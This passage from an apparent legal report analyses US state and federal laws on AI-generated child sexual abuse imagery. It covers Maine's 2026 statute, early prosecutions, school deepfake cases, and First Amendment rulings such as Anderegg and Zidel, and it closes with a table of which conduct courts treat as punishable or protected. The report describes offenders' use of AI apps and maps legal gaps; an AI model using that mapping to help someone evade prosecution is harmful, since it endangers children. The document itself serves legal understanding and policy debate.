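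Kuhn's wider proposal returned as LD 524 after newspapers reported the soccer case. Davis reports that the Maine Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called it "well-intentioned but dangerously overbroad" because the phrase "appear to depict" a minor could cover non-obscene artistic work that involved no actual child. The enacted version largely addresses that objection. According to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026), the law covers altered images that appear to show an identifiable child, and any other image only if it is obscene. It also lets a jury infer from the image itself that the person is under 18 and is an identifiable child. Previously, this rule explicitly applied only to possession charges.

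Maine's governor signed the bill on 16 April 2026, and it took effect that day. Laws there normally take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, but legislators declared an emergency, saying that people already making such images "cannot be prosecuted", according to BillTrack50's *An Act to Protect Children from Technology-facilitated Sexual Abuse*.

The new law cannot apply to what the man did in 2025, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But it covers possession, so prosecutors could presumably charge him if he still had the images after 16 April and the children were recognisable.

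### Early prosecutions

News reports describe only a handful of prosecutions under the state provisions, and fewer that have ended. The best documented began in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, in January 2026. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Illinois with three class D felony counts of possession under Wisconsin's 2024 law (Ramirez, 2026, *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*). They allege that he used AI and photographs of a 15-year-old girl he knew to make sexual images and videos. Investigators recovered 50 files from his phone, and he told them he had not shared any.

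Ramirez mentions no other charges. A court released the man on a $10,000 bond and barred him from using any AI application while the case continues. The Wisconsin law applies even if the child does not exist, so prosecutors do not have to prove who the girl is. The man's lawyer and the lawyer for another man facing similar charges have questioned whether the law is constitutional, and both expect it to be challenged.

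Hayes reports that in December 2025 a 64-year-old man from Columbia, Missouri, pleaded guilty to keeping AI-generated CSAM on his phone, where police had found more than 130 images, and received seven years in prison. According to court documents, he admitted making the images with an AI app. Hayes describes the case alongside Missouri's possession offence, which covers images of identifiable children and obscene images of any minor, but does not say which kind these were or whether he faced other charges. If prosecutors relied on the computer-image wording from 2006, the clearest success so far had little to do with recent legislation.

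Many of the better-known AI cases are federal. A child psychiatrist in North Carolina, whom CHILD USA cites as an early example, was sentenced to 40 years in 2023 for both sexually exploiting a minor and altering photographs of clothed children. In Minnesota, federal prosecutors have charged a former school recess monitor with using AI to make abuse images from photographs he took of pupils, according to the Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse*. Both cases involved real children, and many states' laws would now cover the images too.

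Nobody appears to publish a national total of charges or convictions under the state laws, and the trackers count only statutes. *Image Abuse Compilation* (Swann, New and Newman, 2025), written for AEquitas, an organisation that advises prosecutors, reviews state statutes and summarises court decisions. But a guilty plea like the one in Missouri seldom produces a written opinion, so even a thorough collection of case law would miss many convictions. The available sources therefore don't show how often prosecutors use the new provisions, or how often they add them to charges over photographs of real abuse.

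### When the offender is a teenager

Many cases involve students who alter pictures of classmates. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 15% of students knew of at least one sexual or intimate deepfake of someone connected with their school, Unger reports. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two teenage boys shared hundreds of fake nude images of local girls on the chat platform Discord. The case came to light in December 2023, a year before Pennsylvania's amendment took effect, so any charges had to be based on older law. Colorado prosecutors brought a case against a 14-year-old under that state's older law and lost.

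The newer statutes make such charges easier to prove, but legislators wrote most of them with adult offenders in mind. New Hampshire's offence is a felony and requires registration. In North Dakota, possessing 20 or more images raises the offence from a class C to a class B felony, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026). A student who alters pictures of several classmates could soon reach that number. Juvenile courts usually soften these consequences because they handle most defendants under 18 and do not impose ordinary adult sentences. They also tend to keep their records closed, which makes outcomes in school cases especially hard to trace.

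Colorado's lighter penalties for minors do not extend to making the images, which is often the central act in a school case.

Victims can take some legal action without a prosecutor. Maine's 2025 law lets people seek a protection order if someone has shared an altered image of them, according to Maine House Democrats' *Governor signs Kuhn legislation to protect Mainers from deceptive artificial intelligence*. CHILD USA counted at least 21 states that let CSAM victims sue for damages, though many of those laws predate AI and may require that a child took part in making the material. A 16-year-old in New Jersey has sued the company behind ClothOff, an app she says classmates used to alter photographs of her at 14. Her federal complaint, filed in October 2025, alleges that the company made the app available to everyone without safeguards against producing CSAM.

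## Are these laws constitutional?

In most states, a ban on altered images of real children will probably survive a First Amendment challenge. For wholly synthetic images, the answer depends on whether the image depicts an actual child, whether it is obscene, and whether the defendant made it, shared it or only kept it at home. Judges have barely begun to rule on the statutes passed since 2023, so most of the law comes from cases about older bans, including one federal case about AI.

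### Images of an actual child

Maryland's possession statute covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child". The state's intermediate appeals court upheld it in March 2025 in *Douglas A. Brasse v. State of Maryland*. A trial court had convicted Brasse of possessing a video of a real child, which the First Amendment does not protect. He could still challenge the statute because the overbreadth doctrine lets a defendant whose own conduct is punishable argue that a law also bans a substantial amount of protected speech by other people. Such challenges seldom succeed, because the unconstitutional applications must be realistic and numerous compared with the lawful ones.

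Brasse argued that the law covered children who do not exist. The wording gives him some support, because the test is what "an ordinary person would conclude" from looking at the image, which sounds like a test of appearance. But the court read "actual and identifiable" to require a real child whose identity someone can establish. It relied partly on the history of the 2019 amendment, which legislators had aimed at deepfakes and a sponsor thought was "narrow enough to survive" a First Amendment challenge. Read this way, the law resembles the federal ban on altered images, which the Supreme Court left in place in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, rather than the ban on synthetic images, which it struck down.

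An image generated without using any particular child might still happen to look like a real child whom prosecutors can identify. The court accepted that the statute might then cover protected speech, but it knew of no such prosecution and would not strike down the law over a hypothetical one. A defendant in that position could presumably still challenge the law as applied to their own case. No higher court appears to have reviewed the decision.

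The Maryland court joined a clear majority on altered images. Graeff cites three federal appeals courts, the Illinois Supreme Court and an Alabama appeals court, which all held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images made with a real child's face. They reasoned that such images harm the child's reputation and emotional wellbeing. The US Supreme Court declined to review four of these five rulings, which left them in force without endorsing them.

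The main decision on the other side is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *State v. Zidel* (2008). The defendant had altered images of girls whose parents identified them as under 16, and he told police that the pictures were his "personal fantasy". The court held that convicting him of mere possession violated the First Amendment. It found "no demonstrable harm" to a child if the image stays with the person who has it, according to *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025). Justice Gary Hicks dissented, writing that "a child need not actually engage in the sexual activity depicted" to be a victim, as quoted in *Court Rules that Children’s Faces Put on Adult Bodies Does Not Constitute Child Porn* (Turley, 2008).

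*Zidel* exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning. If the harm is to the child's reputation, it is hard to see how an image that nobody else sees could cause it. Jason points out that the child may learn that the image exists only because of a trial. Jason argues that using a child's likeness for sexual gratification violates the child's dignity, whether or not the child ever finds out. One of the majority cases supports this view. The Sixth Circuit ruled against a lawyer who had made altered images to show a jury how easily photographs could be altered. He openly said that the images came from innocent photographs, so nobody could have been deceived, but the court still found that the children had suffered harm.

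Possession bans also have a more practical justification. The Supreme Court allowed them in *Osborne v. Ohio* partly because they encourage people to destroy the images, and a digital file that someone keeps can later reach thousands of people. Other states will probably continue to reject *Zidel*, but it remains a serious obstacle to possession charges in New Hampshire. It does not directly decide whether that state's 2026 felony of creating such images with AI is valid.

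### Obscene images of no actual child

Indiana prosecutors charged a defendant with two felony counts of possessing manga and anime images. On appeal, the state conceded that *Stanley v. Georgia* and *Free Speech Coalition* together barred it from prosecuting someone for viewing or keeping obscene synthetic images at home. In *FG v. State*, Judge Brown (2024) therefore reversed the trial court's refusal to dismiss the charges. The decision carries limited weight because the state did not defend the prosecution on appeal. The state also said that existing case law did not settle the status of realistic images made with actual children's faces.

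The federal government did contest the question, and lost, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors in Wisconsin allege that the defendant used AI to make photorealistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They brought four charges under 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, the federal statute on obscene images of minors: producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16 and possessing them. They concede that the images depict no actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed before trial. A three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Lee.

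The government first argued that *Stanley*, which protects the private possession of obscenity at home, did not apply because the federal offence required a link to interstate commerce and so punished more than possession. Lee replied that this requirement mainly gives Congress the power to legislate, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscenity involving adults. The court disagreed because that decision had depended on where the material was, not what it showed.

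*Stanley* itself had left room for "compelling reasons" to override the right, and the government offered four. The court found that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected each one:

- Offenders could use the images to groom children. The court accepted that abusers use obscene images in this way, and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than cartoons. But the Supreme Court had held that the government may not ban speech because it makes a future crime more likely.
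- The images could normalise sexual activity with children. The Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, and the government offered no new evidence of one.
- A ban would shrink the market for real CSAM. The Supreme Court had found this implausible. If synthetic images were a full substitute, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children.
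- Realistic synthetic images make it hard to prove that a real image is real, and investigators waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had ruled out banning lawful speech for that reason.

The court looked at some of the research on normalisation and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside their offence. But the commission had reported in 2012 that most research did not show that viewing CSAM, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences.

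The fourth answer is the least convincing. In 2002 the Supreme Court protected speech that was neither obscene nor a record of abuse. The images in *Anderegg* are allegedly obscene. If they are, the First Amendment does not protect them as speech and protects only the privacy of the person who keeps them at home. A reason too weak to justify banning protected speech might still be strong enough to override that narrower right. The government made this distinction, but the court essentially replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same justifications before. That may be the right approach for a lower court, but it leaves the Supreme Court to decide whether the distinction matters.

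Two of the three judges asked for "additional guidance" if a suitable case arises, in a separate concurrence that Judge Lee wrote and Judge Kolar joined. They recalled Justice Clarence Thomas's 2002 warning about technology and a similar one from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. If people train AI models on real abuse images, demand for synthetic images could create demand for real ones, which is the kind of harm that justified the possession ban in *Osborne*. The judges said the record was too thin to decide such questions.

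### What the ruling leaves in place

*Anderegg* held one provision of § 1466A unconstitutional as applied to one defendant's possession at home, but did not strike down the statute. The other three charges still stand. The appeals court did not rule on whether they are constitutional, because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge. State courts must follow the Supreme Court decisions on which the Seventh Circuit relied, but they do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit itself, even in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the states it covers.

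The ruling is also of little help to the Wisconsin defendant accused of altering photographs of a 15-year-old girl, because his case involves a real child. He would need an argument closer to the one in *Zidel*.

The reasoning is a bigger problem for state laws that avoid conflict with *Free Speech Coalition* by requiring obscenity. California, North Carolina and Texas all punish the possession of obscene synthetic images, so defendants there could raise the same defence. *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, made this objection while California's bill was pending. It noted that the bill followed the *Miller* test for obscenity, but that *Stanley* protects possession even of obscene material.

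The protection largely disappears outside the home. The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to people who import obscene material for private use or carry it across state lines. *Stanley* may therefore not protect material on a phone that police find in a car or at a workplace, even if it would protect the same material at home.

Receiving an image is also different from keeping it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a jury had convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images. The Eighth Circuit rejected his constitutional challenge because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the conviction, stressing that it concerned a hand-drawn cartoon that showed no real or real-looking person (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

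Together, these rules let people keep an obscene synthetic image at home but not receive it from anyone else. The ban on receiving made the right in *Stanley* almost useless when obscenity came on film, because somebody had to supply the film. A person who generates an image on a home computer needs no supplier, so much now depends on whether the right to keep such an image includes a right to make it. The court in *Anderegg* did not decide that question.

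No petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review in *Anderegg* appears to be public as of early December 2026. The usual 90-day deadline for seeking Supreme Court review passed on 23 November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and a timely rehearing petition would restart the 90 days.

### Should the Supreme Court change its precedents?

Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Supreme Court to take up the issue. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows the need to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM "at scale", and that its reasoning at least deserves another look.

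*Virtual Vice* (Wilder, 2024) makes the most detailed case for change, arguing that the Court should let governments ban wholly synthetic images on the same terms as real ones. Wilder accepts that the 2002 decision was probably right for the technology of its time, but argues that if a model has learned from images of real abuse, everything it generates is in some sense a record of that abuse, so synthetic images can now have real victims.

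This argument does not fully support Wilder's conclusion. It does not cover models trained without such material, and it stretches the word "record" to include pictures that resemble none of the children in the training data. It also may not require a change of precedent, since Pfefferkorn, who has a similar theory about training data, treats a ban on such images as compatible with the existing decisions. A legislature could test that theory by making the model's training an element of the offence, though prosecutors would then have to prove how the model was trained.

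Wilder's argument about the market is more persuasive. In 2002, the Supreme Court reasoned that if synthetic images were interchangeable with real ones, they would drive the real ones out. Both now circulate, and Wilder cites journalists who found sellers using synthetic images to attract customers for real CSAM. This undermines the Court's prediction, but it does not show that synthetic images increase the total amount of abuse. It is also mainly a reason to punish sellers and distributors, which states can already do if the images are obscene.

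Wilder doubts that obscenity law is enough, because offenders could share images only within closed groups whose members would not find them offensive. That worry seems overstated. California's definition, for example, uses "contemporary statewide standards", so it should not matter what members of a private forum find offensive.

The grooming argument has a similar answer, because showing such an image to a child can be a crime in itself. In *Anderegg*, the charge of transferring obscene material to a minor survives. Supporters of a wider ban would reply that police often learn of grooming only after the harm, and that a possession offence lets them act earlier. But the same reasoning could justify banning many things that abusers use, including adult pornography. Wilder concedes that studies have not established a causal link between the images and abuse. A 2008 experiment found that people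 who had viewed synthetic images were quicker to associate minors with sex, but no more likely to act on the association.

The best reason to revisit *Free Speech Coalition* is probably the difficulty of proving that a real image is not AI-generated. In a 2008 dissent quoted by Wilder, Justice David Souter said that he would reconsider how much protection to give material made without real children if technology "left no other effective way" to stop the exploitation of children. Federal law does give prosecutors another way, by letting them charge a realistic image as CSAM unless the defendant proves that no actual minor was involved. Jason cites research that found few cases in which this defence was more than "a creative trial strategy". But that research dates from 2021, before realistic AI images were common, and the defence will become more credible as they spread.

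Civil liberties advocates mainly object that governments should not punish people for private fantasies that involve no victim. The ACLU and Maine's defence lawyers have also warned that broad wording can cover work that isn't obscene. A ruling that upheld bans only on obscene, photorealistic images would address the concern about wording but not the objection to punishing private fantasies. It would require the Court to narrow *Stanley* but leave *Free Speech Coalition* largely intact.

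### An appearance standard without an obscenity requirement

The state laws most open to challenge are those, like Alabama's, that cover realistic images of children who do not exist, even if the images are not obscene. The central term in these laws is "indistinguishable". O'Connor would have upheld the 1996 federal ban on synthetic images by reading it to cover only those "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones, but only two other justices joined that part of her opinion. Congress adopted her wording in 2003 and several states now use similar language, but the majority had specifically objected to banning "realistic images of children who do not exist".

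Under current precedent, the result depends on both the image and the conduct:

| Conduct | Altered image of a real child | Synthetic image, obscenity not proved | Synthetic image, obscenity proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping it at home | Probably punishable, except in New Hampshire | Protected | Protected, according to *Anderegg* |
| Sharing it | Punishable | Protected | Punishable |
| Making it at home | Probably punishable | Protected | Punishable if made to share; otherwise unsettled |

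If the child does not exist and the statute requires only that the image appear to show a minor, the prosecution falls in the middle column. Even if the image is in fact obscene, that does not change this unless the statute requires prosecutors to prove obscenity.

A defendant with an altered image of a real child might also challenge such a law as overbroad, as Brasse did in Maryland. The state would reply that the law exempts drawings and young-looking adults, so it bans far less protected speech than the 1996 act did. But as AI improves, more of the images that pass for real will depict no real person, and a larger share of what the law covers will be protected speech.

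State courts can uphold an otherwise overbroad law by reading it narrowly. That was easier in Maryland, where the statute refers to an "actual and identifiable child", than it would be in Alabama, where the definition depends only on what a reasonable person would conclude. An Alabama court would have to add a requirement that the legislature left out.
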